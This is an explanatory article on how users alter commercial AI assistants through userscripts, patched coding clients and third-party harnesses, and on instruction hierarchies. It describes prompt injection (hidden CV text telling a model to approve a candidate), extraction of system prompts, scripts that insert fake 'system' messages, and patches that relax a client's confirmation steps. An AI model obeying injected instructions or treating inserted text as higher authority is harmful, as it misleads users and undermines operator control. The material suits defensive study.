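# User modifications of commercial AI assistants: browser scripts, patched clients and third-party harnesses

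## What stands between a user and the model in a hosted assistant?

User modifications of AI assistants are changes that people make to the software between themselves and a model they do not run. In hosted assistants such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google), the model runs on the provider's servers, and the user reaches it through a website, an app or a command-line program. The software on the user's side, called the client, sends requests to the provider and shows the replies. Because the client runs on the user's machine, the user can alter it, with or without the provider's approval. The model stays on the provider's servers, so how much a modification can achieve depends largely on what else the provider keeps there.

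### The path of one message

When someone types a question into a chat page and presses Enter, the page sends the provider's server a request containing the question and settings such as the chosen model. The page is a program that the provider wrote and the browser runs. The server checks which account sent the request, adds text of its own and passes the result to the model. The model writes its answer in pieces, which the server streams back and the page displays. Providers may also run safety classifiers, which are separate programs, often smaller models, that score a request or an answer for prohibited content and can block it.

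| Step | Who controls it | Can the user reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Page, app or command-line program | The provider writes it; it runs on the user's machine | Yes |
| Request | The client builds it | Yes, until it leaves the machine |
| Text added on the server | The provider | No |
| Safety classifiers on the server | The provider | No |
| Model | The provider | No |
| Display of the answer | The client | Yes, for whatever the server sends |

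The middle of this path is easiest to see in coding assistants, because much of their software runs on the user's computer. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) traced a request from Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding program, which he helps to build. Codex is a harness, meaning software that assembles a model's prompt, gives it tools, runs its actions and manages its memory. For each request, it fills in three main fields. The first holds general instructions on how to work. The second lists the tools, which are actions the model may ask for, such as running a command. The third holds the conversation. Before the user's first words, Codex inserts a description of what the program may access on the computer, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the current folder.

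OpenAI's server then turns these fields into the prompt. It puts a system message, the tools and the instructions at the front, in an order it sets. The server writes only the system message, and the client supplies the tools and instructions. On Bolin's account, a Codex user can therefore read and rewrite everything before the question except the system message. The default instructions ship inside the program, whose code is public, and a user can replace them by changing a line in a configuration file.

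If the model returns a tool request, Codex runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to the conversation history and sends it all back. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. The context is all the text the model receives for one reply, including the system prompt, conversation, files and tool results. Each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens, which are the word fragments it processes. When a conversation nears this limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute. The server keeps no running record between these requests, so a person who edits the history that Codex sends also changes the model's context. Chat websites usually store the conversation on the provider's side, which gives their users fewer ways to edit it.

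The system prompt is the set of instructions that a product's developer places before the conversation. These can be as mundane as a line Lawfare quotes from the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, about leaving out bullet points and bold type when a user asks for minimal formatting. Lawfare also reports that Anthropic publishes such prompts while other laboratories keep theirs private. This contrast holds better for chat products than for coding clients, since anyone can read the Codex instructions.

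The label "system" causes some confusion. Asimov's Addendum's *Chat Templates* points out that when a software developer sends OpenAI's open models a "system" message, the model receives it as a "developer" message, below a true system message that the developer didn't write and that contains dates, reasoning settings and a statement of identity. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, active in February 2026, includes a complaint that a date OpenAI injects into the prompt breaks evaluations. From here on, "injected instruction" means any text that someone other than the typing user adds to the context, whether a provider, a script or an attacker.

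Many current models also write reasoning text, or "thinking", before they answer. Providers may show it, summarise it or withhold it. Codex receives a summary plus an encrypted block that only OpenAI's server can decrypt; the client stores the block and sends it back with the next request. Modifying the client cannot recover text that the server never sent in readable form. OpenAI gives one reason for withholding reasoning text in its guide to harmony, the prompt format of its downloadable gpt-oss models. It did not train this text to the same safety standard as the final answer, and it advises developers not to show it to their users.

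The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this text the model produces. In harmony, it is a single line of the system message, set to low, medium (the default) or high. A lower setting gives faster replies and uses fewer tokens. For gpt-oss, at least, this setting is itself text in the context, which helps to explain why people try to influence reasoning by adding words to a prompt.

### One sequence of text, several ranks of authority

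The harmony guide also shows how software turns the whole exchange into a single sequence of tokens, which the model receives as its prompt. Each message consists of an opening marker, a role label (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), a separator, the content and a closing marker. OpenAI modelled the format on the interface that Codex uses, so it is a reasonable guide to the hosted models, though not proof of how OpenAI formats their text internally.

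Those labels do not enforce a separation between instructions and data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A database can keep commands apart from stored data, so a properly written program never executes a customer's name as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. If a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the model receives both instructions in the same stream and may follow either. He thinks developers may never fully solve this problem, and he describes the available remedies, including training, as attempts to overlay a distinction that the technology lacks.

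Providers train models to give some sources of instructions more weight than others, because a product that treated every sentence equally would be close to unusable. A shop's assistant would drop its instructions as soon as it read a request to do so from a customer or on a web page it had opened. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) compares the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposes training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict.

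OpenAI currently ranks the sources of instructions, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise rule for applying this order. The rule starts with the set of all possible replies and goes through the sources from the top down, each time keeping only the replies that satisfy that source. If no remaining reply does, the set stays the same and that source's demand is ignored. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the developer wants the answer in a particular data format and the user asks for the PIN, the model should refuse in the developer's format.

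Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on 16 sets of conflicting instructions and found that it respected their order of priority 84.1% of the time on average. Further training on conflicts written by an attacking model raised the figure to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. These are OpenAI's own measurements on one small model, so the exact figures may not carry over to its larger ones. Obedience to the developer over the user improved from 83% to 95%, while obedience to the system message over the developer stayed at 86%. This matters for anyone who edits a client, because Codex places its permission notes and a user's saved developer instructions at the developer's rank.

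A few fixed ranks may also be too coarse for harnesses that mix configuration files, add-on instructions and tool results. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes attaching a number to each instruction, so that one message can contain passages of different rank. In its experiments, changing the numbers affected how current models behaved even when the order of the ranks stayed the same. A true permission system would not behave this way, and the result fits David C's view that authority inside a context is a learned habit.

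*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, distinguishes between Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build on Anthropic's service, usually by writing the system prompt) and users. Trust decreases in roughly that order, but this "is not a strict hierarchy", because users have some entitlements that operators cannot remove, and an operator who asks for clearly harmful things loses trust. Claude should treat documents, search results and tool outputs as information and should not obey instructions found inside them.

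Anthropic also assigns the ranks by position in the conversation, not identity. A developer who writes a system prompt and then chats under it is both operator and user. By the same logic, a person who rewrites the system prompt inside a client is writing from the operator's position, whether or not Anthropic intended this. But operators can adjust Claude's behaviour only within bounds that Anthropic sets.

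OpenAI draws a similar boundary in its Model Spec, the public statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults such as tone, which they can. For example, a user can ask the model to insult them for fun, but the model should refuse to help with a bomb. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision to the Spec on August 18, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another on October 29.

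Providers instil much of this in training, so it does not appear in any prompt file. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, noted that Anthropic's constitution runs to over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published Opus 4.5 system prompt, and that Anthropic uses it in training rather than including it in that prompt. Deleting a system prompt therefore leaves the trained behaviour in place. It also leaves the monitoring and policy enforcement that OpenAI counts among the layers outside the model.

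### Subscription login and metered access

Every request must identify the account it belongs to, commonly through a subscription login or an API key. Subscribers sign in to the provider's website or program and pay a flat monthly fee for use up to some limit. Customers with metered access get a key to the provider's API (application programming interface, the interface meant for other software) and pay by volume. For example, AI/ML API, which resells access to various companies' models, charges by the number of tokens generated, so a customer who asks for three alternative answers pays for all three.

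The two routes can lead to the same model, but they give the customer different roles. An API customer normally writes the system prompt and may use any client. Anthropic calls this customer an operator, who has accepted its usage policies and the responsibility that comes with them. A subscriber to a chat product is a user, and the provider writes the system prompt and chooses the client.

An API customer who turns up the reasoning effort pays for the extra tokens, but when a subscriber does it, the provider bears the cost until the subscriber reaches the plan's limit. Heavy users therefore have a reason to want the flat fee with a client of their choice, and providers have a reason to object. Most disputes over replacement clients start from this conflict.

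### Four kinds of modification

The mildest changes use settings that the provider offers. ChatGPT has custom instructions, a box for standing preferences. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding client, has output styles, which are saved files that alter the system prompt. A setting is official because the provider permits it, and some official settings allow large changes. According to its September 2025 documentation, Anthropic let developers who build on Claude Code's machinery either add to the standard system prompt or replace it. Adding text keeps the built-in safety instructions, while replacing the prompt removes them and the default tools unless the developer puts them back.

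Scripts that alter a web page need no such permission. A userscript is a small program that a browser add-on runs on a page to change it. The practice is much older than chat assistants. Greasemonkey, the Firefox add-on that popularised it, appeared in late 2004, and by January 20, 2005 there were "quite a few already", according to *GreaseMonkeyUserScripts* (Willison, 2005), which pointed to a list of scripts. People used them to restyle pages, fix display faults or embed price comparisons in online shops. A userscript can read and change the DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's live representation of the page. On a chat page, it can add words to the message box or hide part of a reply. The server receives the added words as part of the user's message, so they carry only the user's authority.

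A patch changes the files of an installed program, here usually the prompts stored in them. Codex users have little need to patch the main instructions, since they can change them with a setting. Where a client has no such setting, a patch can replace text that the provider meant to write itself, and the client then sends the new text to the model in the same place and with the same priority as the original. The next update may well overwrite the patch.

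The furthest step is to replace the provider's client with a third-party harness, one made by someone other than the model's provider. The harness's maker then decides on the instructions, the tools, how memory is handled and the limits on what the program may do to the user's computer. Using a harness with an API key is ordinary, since providers sell API access for that purpose. Using one with a subscription login is contested, and it is hard to police because the server receives only the request, not the program that built it. To exclude other clients, a provider has to infer their presence from the traffic or add client attestation, a technical check of whether a request comes from the provider's own unaltered software.

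## What can a browser script change in a chat assistant?

A browser script runs inside the provider's own chat page. It can change what the page displays, operate the page's controls, or alter a request before it leaves the browser. People install userscripts or extensions, which are packaged add-ons from a browser's store, to do this. A script can affect the model's answer only by changing what reaches the server, so shortening the displayed page has no effect on it. Adding a sentence to the user's message may change the answer a good deal, and the model has no reliable way to tell that a program wrote that sentence.

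### Changing the display

Long conversations slow a chat page down because the browser has to keep hundreds of page elements in memory at once. *AI Chat Turbo*, an extension by schroeder.dev for ChatGPT and Claude, intercepts the conversation data that the server sends and lets the page draw only the latest messages. It shows 20 by default, with a button to load older ones. This doesn't change the model's input, because the provider's server keeps the conversation and builds the prompt from its own copy. Hiding an early mistake on the page therefore doesn't remove it from the prompt.

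schroeder.dev promises that the AI "always sees your entire history", which is too strong, because providers do some trimming of their own. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) warns that ChatGPT truncates a conversation that has grown too long for the model, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and that the user may not know which parts remain. On paid Claude plans with code execution switched on, Anthropic has Claude summarise earlier messages as the conversation nears the context limit, though Claude can still consult the full history. That limit ranges from 200,000 tokens to a million, depending on the model. So a user may see 20 messages while the model receives 200, or scroll through 200 while the model works from a summary of most of them.

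Tu's *Thinking Claude* extension also changes the display. It finds code blocks labelled "thinking" in Claude's replies and collapses them until the reader clicks. The collapsed text stays in the stored conversation, and Claude will ordinarily receive it as context for later answers.

### Operating the controls and rewriting the request

Anthropic's extended thinking mode has Claude write reasoning text before it answers. In *Auto-Enabling Extending Thinking Mode for Claude*, jython1415 complained that the website left the mode off by default, so he often noticed too late and had to start the chat again. He and Claude wrote a userscript in about five minutes. When he opens a Claude conversation, the script clicks the settings button and turns on extended thinking if it is off. The page then builds the same request as it would after a human click.

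LituDev's userscript *Claude Extended Mode Enforcer* (2025) bypasses the switch by intercepting the page's request to Anthropic's server and inserting the extended-thinking parameter. If the server accepts the parameter, the effect should be the same, although the switch may not show the change. Neither script adds text to the conversation, so the model reasons in a different mode with no message in its context explaining why.

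These scripts depend on details that the provider can change at any time. A script that clicks a button fails when the button moves, and one that edits a request fails when the server stops accepting the old format. *Extended thinking*, in Anthropic's current developer documentation, notes that Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject the manual "enabled" setting and use adaptive thinking instead, in which the model adjusts how much it reasons. Requests from the website may follow different rules from those sent by developers' programs, but a userscript that nobody has updated since April 2025 probably no longer works.

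A script also can't change the conversation on the server just by editing the page. Even developers whose programs send the whole history with each API request can't always edit it freely. For certain accounts and models, Anthropic now returns an error if the developer changes anything before an earlier block of reasoning without removing that block.

### Adding words to the message

The most popular scripts add text to the user's message. They appeared within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Louis's *ChatGPT Google Search*, last updated on December 11 of that year, offered Google search on the ChatGPT page, but it is unclear from its one-line description whether the results went into the prompt. WebChatGPT searches the web and adds relevant results to the user's prompt, according to Extensions Hub's *WebChatGPT*, so it could give the model recent information without any change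 to the model. Firefox-Stats' *WebChatGPT* dates the extension's Firefox version to January 5, 2023. Extensions Hub later advertised the extension as a faster alternative to the browsing feature that OpenAI had introduced for paying subscribers, and as available to free users too.

Another early type supplied prompt templates, which are ready-made requests with blanks for the user's details. *AIPRM for ChatGPT collects more than 1,000 prompt templates* (Rocky, 2023) introduced one such extension in March 2023. AIPRM now advertises more than 4,500 templates, many for marketing tasks such as writing a month of blog titles. The model receives the completed template as an ordinary user message. OHAS's *My Prompt* (2025) lets people save their own prompts and reuse them with one click on nine chat sites.

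Since these scripts all edit the same page, they can interfere with each other. Extensions Hub advises people whose WebChatGPT toolbar is missing to disable their other ChatGPT extensions, and AIPRM asks its users to uninstall them.

Other scripts add the same text automatically and repeatedly. Muzammil's *Caveman Mode*, last updated in June 2026, puts "a compact system prompt" before every message on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The prompt instructs the model to reply tersely at one of three levels: "Lite" removes filler, "Full" drops articles and allows sentence fragments, and "Ultra" compresses as far as possible. The extension adds a short reminder to follow-up messages to keep the model from returning to its usual style. It also estimates how many tokens each message uses.

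Scripts differ in how much of the text they add is visible to the user. *Claude Deep Think* (2026) appends a reasoning instruction to every message below a visible divider. fjvico's *SyssPrompt* (2026) puts its instructions after a line break at the end of the message, so the user has to scroll down to see them. When the user ticks a rule such as "Be concise", the script adds a sentence to the next message that tells the model to follow the rule from now on. It adds nothing to later messages until the user changes the selection, and if the user unticks the rule, it sends a sentence cancelling it.

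### Why a script's "system prompt" has only a user's authority

Muzammil and fjvico both call their added text a system prompt, which describes its purpose but doesn't determine its rank. The rank comes from the message's role, and under the Model Spec, the application sets that role from outside the model. Typing "system prompt" at the top of a user message therefore doesn't change its role.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers a nearly identical case, in which text in the user's turn claims to come from the operator or from Anthropic. Claude should be wary of giving such text more than a user's level of trust unless something verifies the claim or clearly shows that the user did not write it. Claude can be less wary when the text asks it to be more careful. For example, if the real system prompt allows swearing and the supposed operator text forbids it, Claude can stop swearing,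 because it would do so at any user's request.

The lower rank of user-level instructions barely limits a script like Caveman Mode, because users may change the tone and length of a reply anyway. OpenAI puts as many of its defaults as possible at the "guideline" level, which users can override even implicitly. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. The rank matters when the script's instructions conflict with the provider's. A system message that requires a safety warning should override a user-level instruction to give one-line answers.

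Pasting text into the message can also give someone else's words more authority. Under the Model Spec, tool results and quoted text have no authority of their own, while unquoted instructions in a user message count as the user's. Results from ChatGPT's own search can arrive in a tool message, but if an extension pastes search results into the message box without marking them as quotations, a command on a web page may reach the model as if the user had written it.

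Scripts that change the request itself might be an exception. Hopps (2026), in *DeepSeek System Prompt*, describes a userscript that adds a separate message labelled "system" to DeepSeek's outgoing request. *InjectGPT* (2026) makes a similar claim about replacing ChatGPT's system and developer prompts. Neither description includes a test showing that the server acts on the label. A server can ignore such a message, reject it or give it a lower rank, and OpenAI's rules reserve the system level for OpenAI. Even if the model followed the added text, that would prove little. Hopps's sample prompt asks the model to act as a senior software engineer and always provide code examples, which most assistants would also do for a user. Only a test in which the added text conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction could show what authority it has.

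Even OpenAI's own feature for standing preferences, custom instructions, presented them to the model as the user's words. In *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*, Willison shared text that the developer swyx had extracted from ChatGPT when the feature appeared in July 2023. In that text, the custom instructions were part of the system prompt, introduced as information the user had provided. A model's account of its own prompt can contain errors, and OpenAI may have changed the wording since.

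### Hidden, imitated and actual reasoning

Several of these tools advertise features for Claude's "thinking", and those features do very different things. Folding a block of reasoning only hides it from the reader. The model has already written the text, so folding it has no effect on the answer. Unfolding the block can't reveal reasoning that the provider withholds.

The blocks that Thinking Claude folds are usually passages that Claude writes in the style of reasoning, as part of its answer, because of a prompt. They are usually not the model's separate reasoning text. The prompt instructs Claude to think before every reply in a "raw, organic and stream-of-consciousness way" and to put the result in code blocks with a "thinking" header. One copy circulates under the title *Anthropic Thinking Protocol*, which makes it look official, but it matches the prompt used in Tu's project. Tu last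 updated the extension in November 2024, before Claude had an extended-thinking mode.

This imitation can still improve an answer. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering* recommends asking Claude to work through complex problems step by step because this reduces errors, especially in mathematics and logic, though it makes replies longer and slower. A model produces text one token at a time, so it can use the intermediate results it has already written, even if they aren't labelled as thinking. But a passage written to sound spontaneous may contain a lot that is there only for effect. It is also weak evidence of how the model reached its conclusion, since the prompt dictated its tone and format.

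A script can change the amount of separate reasoning only through a setting that the server recognises. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, gives the example of a developer who enables thinking with a budget of 16,000 tokens within a total output limit of 20,000. The server returns the reasoning in separate blocks from the answer. The scripts by jython1415 and LituDev act on this kind of setting. Claude Deep Think, despite its name, only adds text and leaves the setting unchanged. If extended thinking is already on, a user who also pastes in Tu's protocol could get a real reasoning block followed by an imitation one.

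Words in a message can change a setting if a program translates them. Willison searched the code of Claude Code for "ultrathink", a word users had learned to type when they wanted more reasoning. He found a line that set a thinking budget of 31,999 tokens if the message contained this or a similar phrase. In a client without such a line, "ultrathink" is just part of the prompt, though it may still have some effect. A model that adjusts its own reasoning can take the wording of a request into account, so the distinction between words and settings is less sharp for newer models than it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

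### The same instruction forty times

Suppose a script adds a 150-token instruction to be brief, about 110 English words, to each of 40 messages. The user types 30 tokens each time. (Muzammil does not publish the length of his prompt, so these figures are an illustration and not a measurement of Caveman Mode.)

| Message | Typed by the user | Sent to the server | User's own words in the context so far | Script's instructions in the context so far |
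|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 tokens | 180 tokens | 30 tokens | 150 tokens |
| 10 | 30 tokens | 180 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,500 tokens |
| 40 | 30 tokens | 180 tokens | 1,200 tokens | 6,000 tokens |

While typing, the user sees a short question. After the user presses Enter, the page may show all 180 tokens or, if the script hides its addition, only the 30 the user typed. Either way, the server receives all 180 and stores them as the user's message. By the fortieth message, the script has added 40 × 150 = 6,000 tokens of instructions to the context, five times as much text as the user has written. These instructions take up 3% of a 200,000-token context window, so running out of room is not the main worry.

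The repeated processing adds up faster, because the model has to process the earlier messages again for each new reply. Over the whole conversation, it processes 150 × (1 + 2 + ... + 40) = 123,000 tokens of the same instruction. Providers can cache repeated text, which takes less computation than the total suggests. The instruction may also save as many tokens as it adds, because shorter replies leave less text in the context. This happens when the average reply shrinks by 150 tokens. That saving is plausible in the case Muzammil describes, where a five-word question gets a 500-word answer. If the replies would have been only two sentences long anyway, the script makes the conversation longer.

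Sending the rule once, as SyssPrompt does, would keep the total at 150 tokens and make the user's later wishes clearer. Under the Model Spec, a later message overrides an earlier one of the same rank, so a user who types "explain this fully" at message 25 cancels a brevity rule from message 1. If the script also attaches the rule to message 25, the model receives both instructions in one message, apparently from the user, and it is unclear which one the user means.

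Adding a rule to every message has one advantage in very long chats. When an app replaces the old context with a summary, as Anthropic describes in its teaching material, a rule sent only at the start may be lost. A script that repeats the rule restores it with the next message, while one that has recorded the rule as sent will not send it again.

Someone who reads the transcript later sees 40 demands for brevity that appear to come from the user, and may think the user is very irritable. A researcher studying how people write to assistants would attribute five-sixths of the user-side text to the wrong author. If the script hides its additions, someone who sees a screenshot finds only a polite question and a curt reply, and may conclude that the model is curt by default. Anyone who judges a model from a shared conversation needs to know what was added to it. The divider in Claude Deep Think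 makes the addition visible, though it doesn't show that a script put it there.

### How many people use these tools

Published counts run from three installs to a million users.

| Tool | What it changes | Published count | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPRM | Message text | 1,000,000 users on Chrome | AIPRM |
| WebChatGPT | Message text | 1,000,000 users on Chrome in early 2025 | Firefox-Stats |
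| Thinking Claude | Display | 7,000 users on Chrome | Tu |
| InjectGPT | Request (claimed) | 739 users on Chrome | *InjectGPT* |
| ChatGPT Google Search | Search on the page | 405 users on Chrome | Louis |
| My Prompt | Message text | 97 installs | OHAS |
| Caveman Mode | Message text | 49 users on Firefox | Muzammil |
| AI Chat Turbo | Display | 23 users on Firefox | schroeder.dev |
| Claude Extended Mode Enforcer | Request | 15 installs | LituDev |
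| Claude Deep Think | Message text | 8 users on Chrome | *Claude Deep Think* |
| DeepSeek System Prompt | Request | 5 installs | Hopps |
| SyssPrompt | Message text | 3 installs | fjvico |

The two products with large numbers of users date from ChatGPT's first months and added web results and ready-made prompts. Most tools that adjust the model's style or reasoning have fewer than a hundred recorded users. These figures give no reason to think that style and reasoning scripts have altered more than a tiny fraction of conversations with the big assistants.

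These counts are rough, though. Browser stores list users, while Greasy Fork, the site that hosts most of these userscripts, lists total installs, and neither figure measures how often people use a tool. A small Firefox count is also a poor guide to a tool's total reach. WebChatGPT had a million users on Chrome, but its Firefox page lists 7,102. Tu's Thinking Claude has 28 users on Firefox and 7,000 on Chrome.

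Some use is not counted, because people can write a script for themselves, as jython1415 did, or paste a thinking prompt into a chat by hand. Star History's *richards199999/Thinking-Claude* records about 17,000 stars for Tu's project on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a star works much like a bookmark. That is more than twice the number of people who have the extension, and some of those who starred the project may be using the prompt without the extension.

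## How do users patch or replace the client of a coding assistant?

A coding assistant has to read files and run commands on the user's computer, so its maker usually installs much of the harness there. The installed program often contains the instructions it sends to the model in plain text. Someone who edits the client can rewrite these instructions, whereas a userscript on a chat page mostly adds words to the user's own message.

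How much work this takes depends on the product. Codex users can change a setting, as Bolin described, and can read the default instructions in the program's public code. In April 2026, Willison quoted from a set for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. Google's Gemini CLI is also open source and lets users replace its main system prompt with their own file. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, has offered less to edit because it finishes assembling the prompt on its own servers. Claude Code falls in between. Anthropic installs the harness on the user's machine but doesn't publish the source code or the prompts, and several people have built tools to extract and change the prompts.

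### The prompts inside Claude Code

Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat products, so its secrecy about the coding prompt is a little odd. Parts of the coding prompt are visible while the program runs, and *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) used them to compare two versions. The main system prompt had shrunk from 188 lines to 169, and the tool descriptions from 869 to 851. The tool descriptions, which cover what each tool does and when the model should use it, were therefore about five times as long as the main prompt, so a user who edits only the main prompt leaves most of the instructions unchanged.

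Claude Code's prompts are also scattered through its code as many short strings rather than kept in a single file, and the client combines them differently from one session to the next. Piebald's *tweakcc*, a free program for modifying Claude Code, has to handle these strings. They include the main instructions, the descriptions of 17 built-in tools, and prompts for subagents, which are separate model sessions that the main one starts for tasks such as searching a codebase. Others are for background jobs such as compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary.

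Several public archives collect these strings. Piebald's *Claude Code system prompts* uses a script to extract them from the compiled program. *Unminified prompts and tool definitions for Claude Code* contains a readable copy that transitive-bullshit restored from the compressed code Anthropic distributes. SkillRank's *system_prompts_leaks*, which also covers Codex, Cursor and several chat products, had 43,948 GitHub stars in June 2026.

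Text taken from a program file is better evidence of a model's prompt than the model's own repetition of it. But a collection of these strings doesn't show which ones the client combined in a particular session, and it can't include anything the server adds later.

### How tweakcc edits them

When tweakcc starts, it identifies the installed version of Claude Code and downloads Piebald's list of prompt parts for that version. It saves each part as a separate text file in a folder on the user's machine. A user who wants longer explanations can open the file containing the sentence "Your responses should be short and concise", change it, and run a command to apply the edit. tweakcc then finds the original passage in Claude Code's program and replaces it with the new text.

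How tweakcc replaces the code depends on how the user installed Claude Code. The npm release, distributed through a public library of JavaScript packages, kept its code in a plain text file, which tweakcc edits directly. The native binary is a single executable file with the same JavaScript packed inside, so tweakcc extracts the JavaScript, makes the replacements and packs it back in.

An update to Claude Code overwrites the changes, but the user's edited files survive because tweakcc keeps them in a separate folder. The user can reapply them with one command. If Anthropic has changed a prompt the user hasn't edited, tweakcc updates the user's copy automatically. If the user and Anthropic have both changed the same prompt, tweakcc keeps the user's version and creates a page showing the two sets of edits side by side. The user then decides what to merge and marks the conflict as resolved.

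tweakcc changes more than wording. It can show reasoning text expanded by default, choose a different model for each subagent, and add a line to the startup screen saying that the client is patched. It also offers "toolsets", which limit the tools whose descriptions reach the model. A user who only wants research help could leave just the two web tools, and the model would normally not know that the others exist. Piebald puts the saving from dropping unneeded tools at up to several thousand tokens. Some of its patches relax the client's own confirmation steps, and it can run patch scripts from a web address, which Piebald itself warns could carry malicious code into the client.

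### One user's diagnosis of corner-cutting

Most of tweakcc leaves the choice of edits to the user, but *Claude Code Prompt Patcher*, a script from April 2026, replaces 11 specific passages in the prompts. roman01la (2026) counted 15 to 20 instructions to be minimal, against 3 or 4 to be thorough, and blamed this imbalance for careless work. The script changes an instruction to try the simplest approach first into one to choose the approach that "correctly and completely solves the problem". It adds an exception to the ban on unrequested improvements for nearby code that is broken or contributes to the problem. A subagent that searches the code is no longer told to finish as quickly as possible.

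The count is the author's own reading, and readers can't check all of it because the published table covers only the 11 replaced passages. The count also mixes instructions about how much to write to the user with instructions about how much work to do. For example, one targeted rule said not to use three sentences where one would do, and the original wording already exempted code and tool calls.

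Another patcher, skrabe, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Claude Code's prompts. In *lobotomized-claude-code*, skrabe complains that the "anti-laziness nagging" Anthropic wrote for older models makes newer ones behave worse. skrabe cuts most of the text, rewrites the parts that matter, and provides two sets of prompts for different models. Both patchers may be partly right, since they may have looked at different versions or used different models.

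roman01la did publish a test, though a very small one. The author gave the original and patched clients the same task: rewrite box2d, a physics engine of about 30,000 lines in the C language, in JavaScript with a working demonstration.

| | Original client | Patched client |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,419 | 1,885 |
| Files | 7 | 2 |
| Finding possible collisions | Checks every pair of objects | Uses a search tree, as box2d does |
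| Splits each time step into smaller ones for stability | No | Yes, four |
| box2d constants used | 2 | 10 |

The patched client's result is closer to what roman01la asked for. Checking every pair of 1,000 objects takes about 500,000 comparisons, and the tree avoids most of them. But roman01la reports only one result per client, and a model can produce quite different programs from the same prompt. roman01la also judged the results, and reports no measurements of either engine's speed or physical accuracy. roman01la names three of the replacements as the most effective, but the test can't show this because it applied all 11 together. The test is reasonable evidence that the two clients can produce different work, but weak evidence that the patch caused the difference.

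### Why new releases break patches

roman01la's script searches for exact wording, so it fails whenever Anthropic rewrites a sentence. Comments on roman01la's page record how quickly this happened. Claude Code was at version 2.1.97 on April 9 and at 2.1.113 by April 17. On April 10, a commenter named owenob1 reported that version 2.1.100 no longer contained three of the 11 passages, including the one about trying the simplest approach first. By version 2.1.111, the script could find only six.

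One of the lost passages had said that "three similar lines of code" are better than a premature abstraction. When a user asked Claude to recite the newer prompt, its version of the sentence didn't include the words "of code". If the recital is accurate, deleting those two words was enough to make the patch fail, although the instruction hadn't changed.

owenob1 described the removal of the first three passages as a fix by Anthropic. This is doubtful as a sign that Anthropic accepted the diagnosis. Another commenter's comparison of versions found a new section on text output, introduced in version 2.1.98, that among other things limits the summary at the end of a turn to one or two sentences. Anthropic seems to have rewritten its demand for brevity rather than dropped it.

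A packaging change in version 2.1.113 caused a bigger break. The npm edition also began running a native binary, and the plain file that the script edited no longer held the prompts. Some commenters suspected that Anthropic had done this to spite people who patched prompts. They offered no evidence of that motive, and Piebald's examples include a native binary from version 2.0.60, well before roman01la's script. One user went back to version 2.1.112. Another had the rival product Codex patch the binary, and a third suggested asking Claude to rewrite the script for each new release.

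This work is ongoing because there are so many strings. *tweakcc-fixed*, skrabe's independently maintained version of tweakcc, extracts 383 prompts from Claude Code 2.1.167, compared with 340 in Piebald's list for 2.1.166. The two projects use different extraction programs, and the total depends on what each counts as a separate prompt, so Anthropic probably did not add 43 prompts in one release. One edition of Piebald's archive referred to "110+ strings".

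tweakcc copes better than a fixed script because Piebald publishes a new list for each version, within minutes of release by its own account. It guarantees that prompt edits work on any version it has a list for. skrabe disputes this and claims that the original tweakcc switches off prompt edits for native installations, where the fork applies them. Piebald's documentation describes native binaries as supported, and skrabe has a competing tool to promote, so users would do well to check their own installation.

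Users can easily miss a failed replacement. roman01la's script prints a notice for each passage it can't find, but when the script reapplies the patch automatically after an update, the notices go to a log file. The user may still think the model receives all 11 new instructions when it receives only six.

### What the official routes keep and discard

One commenter liked the instruction to solve problems "correctly and completely" and asked how to add it without replacing anything. Anthropic's *CLI reference* lists a Claude Code command-line option that does this by adding text to the end of the system prompt, and another that replaces the whole prompt. The Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for developers, offers the same two choices. Users can also write a project instruction file, CLAUDE.md, or an output style.

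| Route | Where the new text goes | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | The conversation | The whole system prompt and all tools | Nothing |
| Custom output style | The conversation in recent versions, the system prompt in earlier ones | Tools and safety instructions | Coding instructions, unless the user opts to keep them |
| Appended text | The end of the system prompt | The whole system prompt and all tools | Nothing |
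| Replacement prompt | In place of the system prompt | Most of the messages that the client adds to the conversation | General tool guidance and safety instructions, unless the new prompt supplies them |
| tweakcc patch | The position of the original passage | Every passage the user leaves alone | The passages the user removes |

The model may not follow added text that conflicts with the built-in prompt. Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts* describes instructions in a user message as carrying "marginally less weight" than the same words in the system prompt. Claude Code partly compensates by adding a line before the contents of CLAUDE.md that tells Claude to let them override default behaviour. A few sentences about thoroughness in that file might therefore have achieved much of what roman01la wanted, and updates would not have removed them, but roman01la's test did not include that option.

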